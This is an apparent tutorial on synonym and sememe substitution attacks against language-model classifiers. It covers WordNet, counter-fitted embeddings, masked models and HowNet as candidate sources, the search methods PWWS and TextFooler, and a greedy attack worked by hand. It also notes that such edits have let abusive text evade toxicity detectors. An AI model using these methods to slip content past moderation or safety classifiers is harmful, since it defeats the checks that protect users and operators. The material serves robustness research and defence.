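# Synonym and sememe substitution attacks on language models

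## What a substitution attack is, and what synonyms and sememes are

A substitution attack searches for word replacements that are meant to preserve a text's meaning but make a language model change a correct answer. The usual target is a classifier, a model that assigns a text one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the classifier RoBERTa labelled the phrase "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive, with 99.9% confidence. The attack replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous". RoBERTa labelled the result, "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", negative, with 56.3% confidence.

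The two swaps reversed a verdict that had looked nearly certain, so the attack worked. But nobody would write the new phrase. The article is wrong, and each replacement fits a different sense of the original word. "Impertinent" means "smart" only when describing something like a child who talks back, and "odoriferous" means "sweet" only when describing the smell of something like a rose. A charitable reader can probably still guess that the reviewer liked the film.

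The attack in this case is PWWS, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2019. Mozes and colleagues ran it on 1,821 sentences from film reviews, and RoBERTa's accuracy dropped from 94.9% to 57.4%. When they swapped random words for random synonyms, accuracy dropped only to 87.2%. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the search, which picks words according to how they affect the model's output.

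### Adversarial examples in text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. The idea comes from image recognition, where an attacker changes many pixels by tiny amounts and the classifier labels the altered picture differently from the original. The two pictures look identical to a person, so the correct label is clearly still the same.

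Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot change one by an arbitrarily small amount. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) write in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that in text "all changes are perceptible". Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* that changing even one character can alter the meaning or break the grammar. Attackers therefore need a criterion other than imperceptibility, and most researchers have settled on preserving the meaning.

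Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, write the conditions down. Take a text x of L words with the correct answer y, and a target model f (the model under attack) that answers correctly, so that f(x) = y. An altered text x′ counts as a successful adversarial example if:

- f(x′) ≠ y, meaning that the model's answer is now wrong;
- Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε, meaning that the two texts score at least ε for similarity of meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1;
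- ρ, the number of positions at which the words differ divided by L, stays under a set limit.

The similarity score is a proxy for whether y is still the correct answer to x′, which no formula can settle. Li and colleagues use a program to turn each text into a vector, measure the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and set ε at 0.84. They set ρ at 30% of the words for news items, which average 44 words, and 10% for film reviews, which average 208. Such a limit allows few swaps in a short text. In the seven-word phrase about the romantic comedy, two swaps already change 29% of the words.

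Substitutions that preserve a text's meaning usually preserve the correct answer too, but for some tasks they don't. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier that tells Modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Zang and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies gender. If an attacker changes "she" to "he", the model's answer will change, and the new answer will be correct. Validity, meaning whether the altered text still has the same correct answer, always depends on the task.

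Morris and colleagues list four kinds of constraint that an attacker may have to meet: preserving the meaning, keeping the grammar correct, keeping the spelling close to the original, and not making a reader suspect tampering. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning and is grammatical, but anyone who knows the sonnet will suspect that someone has changed it. Which constraints matter depends on the attacker's purpose. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar, whereas people who download a pirated PDF know that someone has altered the file and don't care as long as they can read it.

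The same paper also gives a much clearer example than the odoriferous comedy. Changing "film" to "films" in the sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" was enough to reverse the classification by BERT, the model on which RoBERTa is based. The sentence remains grammatical and expresses the same opinion, so the model's error is hard to defend.

Attackers can also misspell words, add or delete them, or rephrase whole sentences. Substitution is an easy way to produce a limited set of paraphrases because it changes only individual words and keeps the sentence structure. The hard part is finding words that mean the same as the ones they replace.

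### Synonyms, senses and sememes

Few words mean the same thing wherever they occur. "Trunk" can mean part of a car, part of a tree, a torso or an elephant's nose, and each of these meanings is called a sense. WordNet, a lexical database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began in 1985, represents each sense as the set of synonyms that have it (Miller, 1995). "Trunk" therefore appears in several sets, one of which also contains "boot". Two words are synonyms if they share at least one set, so they may be interchangeable in only one sense. A plain list of synonyms for "sweet" mixes its senses, so a substitution drawn from it can describe a romantic comedy with a word about smell.

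Miller's database held more than 166,000 pairs of a word form and a sense. Open English Wordnet (2025) still uses its data. The 2025 edition came out on 31 December and moved proper nouns into a separate resource.

Sememes divide meaning more finely. The word goes back to the American linguist Leonard Bloomfield. *A Set of Postulates for the Science of Language* (Bloomfield, 1926) defines a morpheme as the smallest form that has meaning ("writer" contains two, "write" and "-er") and a sememe as the meaning of a morpheme. He adds that linguistic methods cannot analyse sememes further.

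HowNet, the dictionary that sememe attacks rely on, breaks the meaning of "man" into human, male and adult, and the meaning of "boy" into human, male and child. This is more or less what Bloomfield ruled out. *OpenHowNet* (Qi, Yang et al., 2019), which describes the dictionary, credits him with the concept of a sememe, but by his definition "man" is one morpheme with one sememe, which is not broken down further. Work on substitution attacks uses the word in HowNet's sense, where a sememe is a minimal unit of meaning that serves as a label and comes from a fixed list.

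Zhendong Dong and his son Qiang Dong designed HowNet in the 1990s and published it in 1999. By January 2019 it used 2,187 sememes to describe 229,767 senses of 127,266 Chinese and 104,025 English words. HowNet labels each sense of a word separately, so "apple" has four entries, for the fruit, the tree, the computer and the phone. Each entry has its own small tree of sememes, with the relations between them marked. The entry for the computer includes a sememe for a specific brand, unlike the entry for the fruit.

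Sememes are useful to an attacker because they yield replacements that no lexicographer has listed as synonyms. Zang and colleagues let one word replace another if some sense of the first has the same sememes as some sense of the second. This method finds replacements for many words that have none in WordNet, including proper nouns. However, because only about 2,000 sememes are used to label more than 200,000 senses, senses with the same sememes can differ in meaning.

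### Embeddings, masked language models and the models under attack

The other big source of replacements is statistical: word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that represents a word as a point in space. Training on a large body of text places words that appear in similar contexts near each other, so an attacker can look for replacements among a word's neighbours. GloVe is a widely used set of such embeddings. But "good" and "bad" also appear in very similar contexts, so they end up near each other despite having opposite meanings. Counter-fitted embeddings try to fix this by adjusting the vectors after training so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart.

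An ordinary embedding of this kind gives a word the same numbers in every sentence. A masked language model takes the sentence into account, because it is trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. If "sweet" is hidden in the phrase about the comedy, the model might propose "funny" or "charming". It might also propose "dull", because it is trained only to find words that fit the gap.

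BERT is the best-known masked language model, and it is also among the targets. The first widely cited attacks of this kind targeted LSTMs, which process a text one word at a time while keeping a running summary. BERT and RoBERTa process all the words together. They are first trained on general masked text, and a developer then trains them further on labelled examples of the task. A prompted large language model can work without those examples. The user writes an instruction and a text, and the model writes an answer. A BERT classifier assigns a probability to every label, but a chat model usually returns only words, and the lack of probabilities is a serious loss for an attacker.

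### What the attacker can see

An attacker with access to the model's internals can calculate how a small change in each word's vector would shift the answer. This access gives the attacker the most information, though less than it would with images, because the calculation may point to a spot in the embedding space that matches no actual word. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) note in *Confidence Elicitation* that mapping the result back to real words tends to produce unnatural text that strays from the original meaning.

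Most of the classic attacks need only the model's output probabilities. The attacker replaces a word and, if confidence in the correct label drops from, say, 99% to 90%, keeps the replacement and tries another. With label-only access, the attacker sees only an answer such as "positive" and cannot tell whether a swap that left it unchanged lowered the model's confidence. One way around this is to start with more changes than necessary. The method in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) replaces up to 30% of the words with random synonyms until the answer changes, then restores original words for as long as the answer stays wrong.

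Formento and colleagues call the three levels white-box, grey-box and black-box. Older papers use these terms differently. Alzantot and colleagues, for example, call their attack black-box even though it depends on the model's confidence scores, so comparing published success rates requires checking what the attacker could see rather than relying on the name. Formento and colleagues consider label-only access the realistic case for large commercial models. Their attack prompts the model for its confidence and uses the reply in place of the missing probabilities.

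### From genetic attacks to large models

The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) credits Papernot with the first adversarial examples for text, in 2016. That method aimed to change as few words as possible without regard to meaning, and according to Alzantot and colleagues the results were incoherent. Their own 2018 attack became the template for later ones. It takes a word's neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings and drops those that a language model rates as unlikely in context. A genetic algorithm then keeps a population of altered texts, combines the ones that come closest to fooling the target model, and changes them again.

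Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM that classified film reviews with 90% accuracy. In one review, they changed "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "horrific acting, horrific plot" and "kids" to "youngsters", and the prediction went from 78% negative to 59.8% positive. The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews they tried, changing 14.7% of the words on average. They asked 20 volunteers to label 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original label. The volunteers also compared the altered reviews with the originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average rating was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues call that a small difference, though it is close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5.

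Over the next two years, researchers mostly varied the parts of these attacks. PWWS used WordNet, while BAE and CLARE took their replacements from masked language models. In July 2020, Zang and colleagues presented an attack that combined sememes with a different search method at the main computational linguistics conference. *TextAttack* (2020), an open software framework, split existing attacks into common parts (a goal, a source of replacements, a set of constraints and a search method) so that researchers could change one part and keep the rest. In the same year, Morris and colleagues asked human judges about the output of two leading attacks and found that many of the altered texts did not preserve the original meaning.

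Later work targeted large models. In 2025, Formento and colleagues attacked versions of Llama 3 and Mistral with seven to eight billion parameters. In February 2026, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues published *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, a test of 23 models with up to 235 billion parameters. It is not strictly an attack, because it involves no search. Another language model rewrote each test item once with synonyms, without using the target models' responses, and nearly all the target models scored worse on the rewritten items. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the rewrite changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". This is a new form of the old problem, since only the first phrase names a theory. Work on ordinary classifiers also continues. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*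 (2026) presents another genetic attack, which uses GloVe to guide its choice of words.

One main reason people run these tests is to find weaknesses before somebody exploits them. Zang and colleagues mention spam filters and malware detection, and cite earlier work in which small edits let abusive phrases evade Google's toxic-comment detector. Formento and colleagues worry about medical systems, where an altered description could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

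The other reason is to learn what a model relies on. If changing "film" to "films" flips the verdict, the verdict depended on something besides the reviewer's opinion. Mozes and colleagues found that replacement words tend to be rarer than the words they replace, so word frequency may be one factor. Kostić and colleagues conclude that large models rely more on surface patterns of wording than on abstract knowledge of language.

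Substitutions must meet a higher standard when they are used to study a model than when they are used to evade one. A spammer succeeds if the message gets past the filter, even if it reads clumsily. But if a researcher fools a classifier by substituting a word like "odoriferous", the result may show only that the classifier performs poorly on unusual English.

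## Choosing the replacement words

The attacker first lists the words that may replace each word in the text, called its candidate set. The search then picks replacements only from these sets, so an attack can't change "sweet" to "odoriferous" unless "odoriferous" is in the set for "sweet".

Most attacks replace only content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and skip stop words, which are very common words such as "the", "but" and "I". Swapping "but" for another conjunction can reverse an argument, and "the" has no synonyms. *SEP-Attack* (2026) still replaces only content words. Choosing a source of candidate replacements is harder, because sources differ a lot in how many words they offer and in the kind of similarity they are based on.

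### Synonyms from WordNet

An attacker using WordNet collects every synonym set that contains a word and pools the other members. PWWS works this way, and *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) still takes its synonyms from WordNet. WordNet is useful because lexicographers have judged the words in each set to share a meaning. It also gives the same list every time, so another researcher can repeat the test exactly.

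Pooling the sets, though, ignores which sense of the word the sentence uses. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example of a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". One sense of "recommend" is to express a good opinion of something, and its only synonym is "commend". Another is to push for something, with the synonyms "urge" and "advocate". An attack that pools the sets can change the sentence to "I highly urge it". Most of the PWWS swaps that Chiang and Lee checked used a synonym from the wrong sense.

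Zang and colleagues give typical examples of a WordNet attack choosing synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. It changed "reading the phone book" to "take the phone book", presumably because "read" and "take" are synonyms when a student reads or takes law. It also changed "get their pictures taken" to "puzzle their pictures taken", since "it gets me" can mean "it puzzles me". Identifying the sense first would prevent these errors, but it would also leave fewer substitutes. For example, "recommend" would be left with only "commend".

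Looking up words one at a time also breaks phrases. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks*, point out that "high school" can become "tall school". Their attack first checks whether WordNet has synonyms for a pair of neighbouring words, so it can replace "high school" with "secondary school". This helps, but phrases can have several senses too. In their main example, the attack changes "New York" at the start of a business story to "Empire State", a nickname for the state, although the story was filed from the city.

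### Neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings

Unlike WordNet, embeddings always provide candidates, because every word has a nearest neighbour. But the neighbours can include antonyms. In the GloVe embeddings, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) reports this list and introduces the usual remedy, counter-fitting.

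They start with 31,828 pairs of synonyms and 12,802 pairs of antonyms from existing dictionaries, and shift the word vectors to make a total cost as small as possible. The distance d between two vectors is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The cost adds up, with equal weight:

- max(0, 1 − d) for each pair of antonyms, which reaches zero once the two vectors are at least at right angles;
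- d for each pair of synonyms, which reaches zero only when the vectors point the same way;
- max(0, d − d₀) for each word and each of its original close neighbours, where d₀ is their original distance, so that neighbours don't drift apart without a reason.

The whole procedure takes less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The antonyms are gone, but "afford" is a verb and cannot replace an adjective. The neighbours of "British" now include "London" and "BBC". Counter-fitting can also separate pairs that are in neither dictionary, such as "happiness" and "luck", but it failed to separate "bride" from "groom" or "breakfast" from "dinner".

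Attackers then need to limit which neighbours they consider. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which takes up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and keeps those with the same part of speech as the original word. Alzantot and colleagues set much stricter limits. They take the eight nearest words within a distance of 0.5, then use a language model to keep the four that fit the sentence best. When Zang and colleagues loosened those settings to 20 neighbours, a distance of 1 and ten words kept, the attack succeeded more often, but a smaller share of its successes were valid.

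No cut-off can separate a word's senses, because the word has only one vector for all of them. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) note in *BAE* that "The restaurant service was poor" may become "The restaurant service was broke". They also show TextFooler turning "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". The part-of-speech filter should have rejected "citations", since "offers" is a verb here.

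Candidates from word embeddings can also reverse the opinion a sentence expresses. In an example from Zang and colleagues, "One of the worst films" became "One of the biggest films". "Worst" and "biggest" have similar meanings when they describe a problem or a mistake, but a big film isn't necessarily a bad one.

Such sets also matter for defence. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) defines a word's synonyms as its k nearest neighbours within a fixed distance, and aims to guarantee that the model answers correctly on every text those sets allow. How useful this guarantee is depends on how well the sets are chosen.

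### Predictions from a masked language model

In BAE, Garg and Ramakrishnan hide a word and take BERT's 50 most likely predictions for the gap. They drop predictions that are a different part of speech from the original word, and use a program that compares sentences to drop those that make the new sentence too dissimilar from the original. The second filter is meant to catch words that fit the gap but change the meaning, such as "bad" for "good" in "the food was good".

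*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives BERT the complete sentence, with no word hidden, and takes the most likely predictions for each position as candidates. In the paper's example, "I like the cat", "dog" would be just as good a guess if "cat" were hidden, but leaving "cat" visible makes BERT favour similar words. This method also takes less compute than BAE, because a single pass through BERT yields candidates for every word in the sentence, while BAE needs a new pass for each word.

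BAE's extra passes let it choose later candidates that fit the earlier swaps, because it masks each word in the text as altered so far. BERT-Attack draws all its candidates from the original sentence, so two replacements that each fit that sentence may not fit each other.

BERT can still produce antonyms when the original word is left visible, so BERT-Attack removes them with a dictionary, but only for sentiment classification. Antonyms can be just as harmful in other tasks. For example, replacing "opened" with "closed" would change the answer to many factual questions.

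Rare words are also difficult to replace because BERT splits them into pieces and makes separate predictions for each piece. BERT-Attack tries every combination and keeps the ones to which the model assigns the highest probability. A word split into three pieces, with 50 predictions for each, would have 125,000 combinations.

Masked models produce much more fluent text than the sources described so far. Where TextFooler produced the line about "citations", BAE produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". But this is weaker praise than the original "many delights", and in another example BAE replaced "great" with "decent". Such changes hardly matter if the only labels are positive and negative, but they matter more if the task is to predict a score out of five.

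### A large model told to use synonyms

An attacker can also ask a large language model to choose the replacement words. Formento and colleagues describe "Self-Fool Word Sub", in which the attacker instructs a model to replace words with synonyms while keeping the meaning. The attacker then gives the new text to the same model and checks whether it still answers correctly. If it does, the attacker repeats the process, up to twenty times.

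A large model takes the whole sentence as input, so it should rarely confuse one sense of "recommend" with another. It can also handle phrases and adjust the grammar around a new word. A large model is probably the best source for somebody who wants a few natural-looking variants of a text.

This method has drawbacks for a controlled test. The output is a finished text that doesn't show which other words the model could have used, so there is no set of candidates to inspect, count or use in a guarantee like the one above. The wording may also change between runs or model versions. Asking for a fixed number of candidates for each word and saving them would solve part of this.

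Telling a language model to use synonyms can cause errors. One model changed Maslow's "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". As with "tall school", this replaced the words of a fixed phrase, even though the model could have explained what the phrase meant.

### Words with the same sememes

In full, the HowNet rule of Zang and colleagues is that a word w* may replace a word w if:

- at least one sense of w and at least one sense of w* have identical sememe labels; and
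- w* has the same part of speech as w.

The attack replaces only content words. It strips a word's inflection before looking it up, so "boys" becomes "boy", and then adds the inflection to the replacement. In one example, "the worst films" became "the seediest films", probably because the attack reduced "worst" to "bad", matched it with "seedy", and restored the superlative. This process sometimes produces errors. In another review, "the best oliver stone flick" became "the bestest oliver stone flick".

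A replacement must have exactly the same sememes as the original word. *Incorporating Chinese Characters of Words for Lexical Sememe Prediction* (2018) gives HowNet's entry for the Chinese word for "ironsmith", which is the sememe for human, modified by those for occupation, metal and industrial. A replacement needs all four, so it would have to name some other metalworker. Many entries are less specific. *Chinese Word Sense Embedding with SememeWSD and Synonym Set* (2022) lists three sememes for one sense of "apple" and only one for another. The fewer sememes a sense has, the more words are likely to match it.

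The rule also lets a substitute match any sense of w, not just the one used in the text, so a word that matches the Apple computer could replace "apple" in a recipe. WordNet attacks have the same problem when they pool a word's synonym sets.

The TextAttack framework includes a version of this attack. It leaves stop words alone and never changes the same position twice, but it doesn't separately check that the sentence keeps its meaning, so that depends on the sememes.

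Zang and colleagues show how the sources differ with a sentence from a film review: "She breaks the pie dish and screams out that she is not handicapped." WordNet has no synonyms for "pie". The embeddings give "tart", "pizza" and "cake", but also "shoemaker", probably because "cobbler" can mean either a fruit dessert or a person who mends shoes. HowNet gives 63 words, including "cheese", "popcorn", "ham", "cake", "pizza" and "chocolate".

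### What more candidates do to the search

"Pie" is an extreme case, but sememes generally produce more candidates. Zang and colleagues calculated the average number of candidates per word in three collections of text: IMDB (full film reviews), SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews), and SNLI (pairs of sentences for a task called inference).

| Source | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
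| Embeddings with a language model | 3.44 | 3.27 | 3.42 |
| WordNet | 3.55 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| HowNet sememes | 13.92 | 10.97 | 12.87 |

The embedding figures mostly reflect the attack's settings, which allowed at most four candidates per word. The difference between WordNet and HowNet comes from the dictionaries and the rules for using them.

Having 3.6 times as many candidates per word gives an attack far more than 3.6 times as many texts. An average sentence in SST-2 has 17 words, and Zang and colleagues discard any result in which more than 25% of the words have changed, which allows four changes. Suppose that eight of the 17 words are replaceable and that each has c candidates. There are 8 ways to choose one word to change, 28 ways to choose two, 56 to choose three and 70 to choose four, so the number of possible altered texts is

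8c + 28c² + 56c³ + 70c⁴.

With WordNet's average of 3.08 candidates, this comes to about 8,200 texts. With HowNet's 10.97, it comes to about 1.09 million, or roughly 130 times as many. Most of the total comes from texts with four changes, whose number grows with the fourth power of c. (In reality some words have many candidates and others none, which makes both totals smaller for the same average.)

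With no limit on the number of changes, the total would be (c + 1)⁸ − 1, or about 77,000 texts for WordNet and 421 million for HowNet. *Expanding Scope* (Liu, Cai and Qi, 2023) gives the general formula.

The larger HowNet space contains many more texts that might fool the model, which helps to explain why sememe attacks succeed more often, but an attacker can't try them all. The search that Zang and colleagues use keeps 60 texts and improves them for up to 20 rounds, so it tries on the order of 1,200 texts, or about a seventh of the WordNet space and a thousandth of the HowNet space.

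An attack with 130 times as many texts to choose from has more chances to find one that causes an error, even if its individual replacements are no better. A higher success rate may therefore come from larger candidate sets, so a fair comparison of two sources of replacement words would give each the same number of candidates per word.

### Same meaning, or same kind of thing

Words with the same sememes don't always have the same meaning, although the sememe attack is based on the idea that they should. The list for "pie" includes "popcorn", so HowNet must give some sense of "pie" exactly the same labels as some sense of "popcorn". Both words refer to food, but those labels don't distinguish a pie from popcorn.

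For sentiment, replacing a noun with another of the same kind is often good enough, and arguably a good test, because it changes the facts but not the words that carry the opinion. If "pie" becomes "ham" in the review "The pie was stale and the waiter was rude", the meal is different but the opinion is just as negative. A classifier that now calls the review positive has made a real mistake.

Words that express an opinion need more care. Zang and colleagues give examples of substitutions that keep the opinion intact, such as "jovial" for "happy" and "dearth" for "lack". But adjectives that HowNet labels alike could differ in strength, and a task with five grades may depend on that difference.

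A replacement word can more easily change the correct answer in inference, where the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Alzantot and colleagues attacked a pair in which the premise describes a runner in purple striving for the finish line, and the hypothesis is "A runner wants to head for the finish line". When they changed "runner" to "racer" in the hypothesis, the model's answer changed from "follows" to "contradicts". Someone striving for a finish line is presumably racing, so the hypothesis still follows and the model's new answer is wrong.

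Suppose the premise is "A woman is eating a pie" and the hypothesis is "A woman is eating pie". If the attack changes the hypothesis to "A woman is eating ham", the hypothesis no longer follows from the premise, so a model that changes its answer is right. Attacks on inference normally edit only the hypothesis, which makes this problem worse. Changing "pie" to "ham" in both sentences would have preserved the answer.

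Substitution is riskiest in factual questions. If a question asks which fruit Newton supposedly saw fall, and an attack changes the option "apple" to "pear", no correct option remains. Even close synonyms can fail in such questions, as "Ladder of necessities" did, so words that merely belong to the same category are unlikely to preserve the correct answer.

Some attacks use even looser matching criteria. Yang and colleagues, for example, combine candidates from WordNet and HowNet, and accept a HowNet word if it shares just one sememe with the original. "Man" therefore matches "boy", and "boy" matches "ironsmith", because all three have the sememe for human.

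They also replace names with other names of the same type, such as one organisation with another. The replacement is the most frequent name of that type that doesn't occur in texts with the correct label. This is a good way to fool a topic classifier, but it is a doubtful test because a careful reader might also start to wonder about the topic if a business story mentioned an organisation that appears only in sports stories.

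### Chinese and Ukrainian

HowNet began as a Chinese resource, so it is an obvious choice for attacks on Chinese models. But written Chinese has no spaces between words. A character may be a word by itself or part of a longer one, and replacing part of a word can produce nonsense. Liu and colleagues therefore run a program that divides the text into words before they look up replacements.

They also use HowNet differently, taking the five words whose sememes are most similar to the original word's instead of requiring identical labels. A word can then get five candidates even if only one or two are good. In a headline about the death of an anime director, the attack replaced "director" with a word that Liu and colleagues translate as "first chair (in band)". Both people lead performers, but the term doesn't suit an anime director. Volunteers rated the texts from this source lowest for fluency.

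Masked models need adapting too. Many Chinese ones predict a single character at a time, so Liu and colleagues chose XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that can propose words of several characters. Like other masked models, it still proposed some words that changed the meaning of the text. In a hotel review, "There is no Wi-Fi" became a statement that the guest was using it. In a sports headline, the Volvo China Open became the Volvo China Show, and the classifier's label changed from sports to entertainment. Most readers would also label the altered headline as entertainment.

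HowNet covers only Chinese and English. Researchers have tried to predict sememes for words in other languages, beginning in 2018 according to *Modeling Semantic Compositionality with Sememe Knowledge* (2019). In *Precision vs. Perturbation*, Mudryi and Ignatenko (2025) instead adapted TextFooler and BERT-Attack to Ukrainian. They had no counter-fitted embeddings for the language, so they tried ordinary ones and found the words for "not good" and "bad" among the 15 nearest neighbours of "good".

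To run TextFooler on Ukrainian text, researchers fell back on an online synonym dictionary with about 15,000 entries. They removed antonyms using a second dictionary and added some synonyms by hand. Half the words in the resulting dictionary have at least 16 synonyms. The dictionary lists only base forms, but Ukrainian words change their endings for case, number, gender and tense, so a program called pymorphy2 has to put each synonym into the form the sentence requires.

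The program sometimes fails. In a review of a set of markers and pencils, "everything smells nice" became "everything will stink". The tense is wrong, and the dictionary apparently lists words for pleasant and foul smells as synonyms. Even a perfect program couldn't always help, because each Ukrainian noun has a fixed gender, and if a synonym has a different gender, the adjectives around it must change too.

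Words with more than one sense cause trouble here, as they do in English. The word for "teams" can also mean "commands", so substitution turned a headline about Formula 1 teams showing their new cars into one about Formula 1 commands.

For BERT-Attack, Mudryi and Ignatenko stopped combining pieces of words because the combinations rarely had valid endings. They accepted only complete words and filtered out those that were too dissimilar from the original or were another form of it. The results are more grammatical, but the replacements can still change the meaning. For example, "Very nice cookie! Fresh, aromatic" became "Very nice milk! Fresh, aromatic", which would pass a grammar check because both nouns are neuter in Ukrainian and every adjective still agrees.

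The replacements that most often made the classifiers wrong include "wonderful" to "good", "billion" to "million" and "Lviv region" to "Donbas". In another headline, Poland and France's plan to build a tank became a joint project of Ukraine and France. The story is still about politics, so the topic label is still correct, but the replacement changes the answer to a question about who is building the tank.

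### Which source suits which task

In the table, we assume that the attacker filters for part of speech and wants the correct answer to stay the same. "Sentiment" means a choice between positive and negative.

| Source | Sentiment | Topic | Inference and factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | Suitable if the attacker first works out the sense | Suitable, with phrases looked up as units | The safest list to start from, if names and technical terms stay unchanged |
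| Counter-fitted embeddings | Suitable with a strict cut-off; check superlatives such as "worst" | Check words for places and organisations | Check every swap, since "bride" and "groom" may be neighbours |
| Masked model, word hidden | Only with a filter for antonyms | Usable for words that don't indicate the topic | Unsuitable |
| Masked model, word visible | Better than hiding the word, but still needs the filter | Usable for words that don't indicate the topic | Check every swap, especially names and numbers |
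| HowNet, identical sememes | Good for nouns; check words that carry the opinion | Often good, since the replacement is the same kind of thing | Unsuitable without a check that the meaning is the same |
| Instructed large model | Good for natural variants; save the output | Good for natural variants; save the output | Usable if the instruction protects names, numbers and technical terms, and someone checks the result |

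## Searching for replacements that change the answer

Once every word has its candidate set, the attacker must choose which words to replace and with what. Trying every combination is feasible only for very short texts. A film review with 50 replaceable words, each with the IMDB average of 13.92 sememe candidates, has about 5 × 10⁵⁸ versions.

The attacker wants the version of the text with the highest score. The score is 1 minus the probability of the correct label or, if the attacker wants a particular wrong label, the probability of that label. With only two labels, these scores are equal.

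*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the effect of a swap depends on the other swaps in the text, so picking the most damaging candidate for each word separately may not give the best attack. In one example, a swap raised BERT's probability for the wrong label by 2.9 millionths on its own, and by 4.8 millionths when the text already contained the replacement "cinema". A simple greedy search is guaranteed to come reasonably close to the best score if swaps have diminishing returns, meaning that a swap never adds more to the score after other swaps than before them. Only one of the 300 texts tested had this property.

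Finding the best combination of replacements is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm always does it in time polynomial in the number of candidates. Attackers instead try a small fraction of the combinations, hoping to find one that works. They measure the effort in queries, each of which is one text sent to the target model. All the searches below need the model to return probabilities, so attackers who see only its labels need different methods.

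### Greedy search, most important words first

A greedy search settles one word at a time and never goes back, so it needs a good order in which to take the words. PWWS gets its name from the way it chooses that order, which Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, set out. For a text x with the correct label y, the attack has four steps:

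1. Replace each word wᵢ in turn with a marker for an unknown word. The resulting drop in the probability of y is the word's saliency, Sᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with wᵢ hidden).
2. Try every candidate for each word, with the rest of the text unaltered, and keep the one that lowers the probability of y the most. Call that drop ΔPᵢ.
3. Give each word the score Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ, where softmax(S)ᵢ is exp(Sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(Sₖ) over all the words in the text.
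4. Make the chosen swaps in descending order of H until the label changes.

The softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights usually differ little, because saliencies are differences between probabilities and are rarely large. A word with a saliency of 0.34 gets only 1.38 times the weight of a word with a saliency of 0.02. The order therefore depends mostly on how much each replacement lowers the probability of the correct label.

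TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, ranks words before it tries any replacements. It deletes each word in turn and scores it by the drop in the probability of y. If the deletion changes the label, it adds the rise in the probability of the new label to the score. It then takes the words in ranked order and tests each word's candidates in the text with the earlier swaps included. If any candidates change the label, the attack picks the one among them that leaves the sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of y the most and moves on to the next word.

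TextFooler has two advantages over PWWS, which chooses all its replacements in the unaltered text. TextFooler can account for how swaps interact, and its last swap is the mildest one that changes the model's answer rather than the most damaging one.

### A greedy attack worked by hand

In this example, where the candidates and all probabilities are invented, a classifier labels the review "It was a dull film with a weak plot" negative with a probability of 0.92. The five words without candidates ("it", "was", "with" and both uses of "a") have a saliency of zero.

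| Word | Saliency | Probability of "negative" with each candidate | ΔP | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.28 | boring 0.95, tedious 0.90, muted 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.032 |
| film | 0.02 | movie 0.91, picture 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| weak | 0.34 | feeble 0.87, frail 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.009 |
| plot | 0.04 | story 0.89, patch 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

PWWS first replaces "dull" with "muted". The probability of "negative" drops to 0.68, so the label stays the same. PWWS then replaces "film" with "picture". This swap lowered the probability by 0.10 on its own, but suppose that it lowers the probability by 0.22 after the first swap, to 0.46. The classifier now labels "It was a muted picture with a weak plot" positive, so the attack has succeeded by changing two of nine words.

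The word with the highest saliency is "weak", but neither of its candidate replacements has much effect. An attack that ordered the words by saliency alone would have replaced "weak" first and "film" last. PWWS avoids this by considering both a word's saliency and how much its replacements affect the model's prediction.

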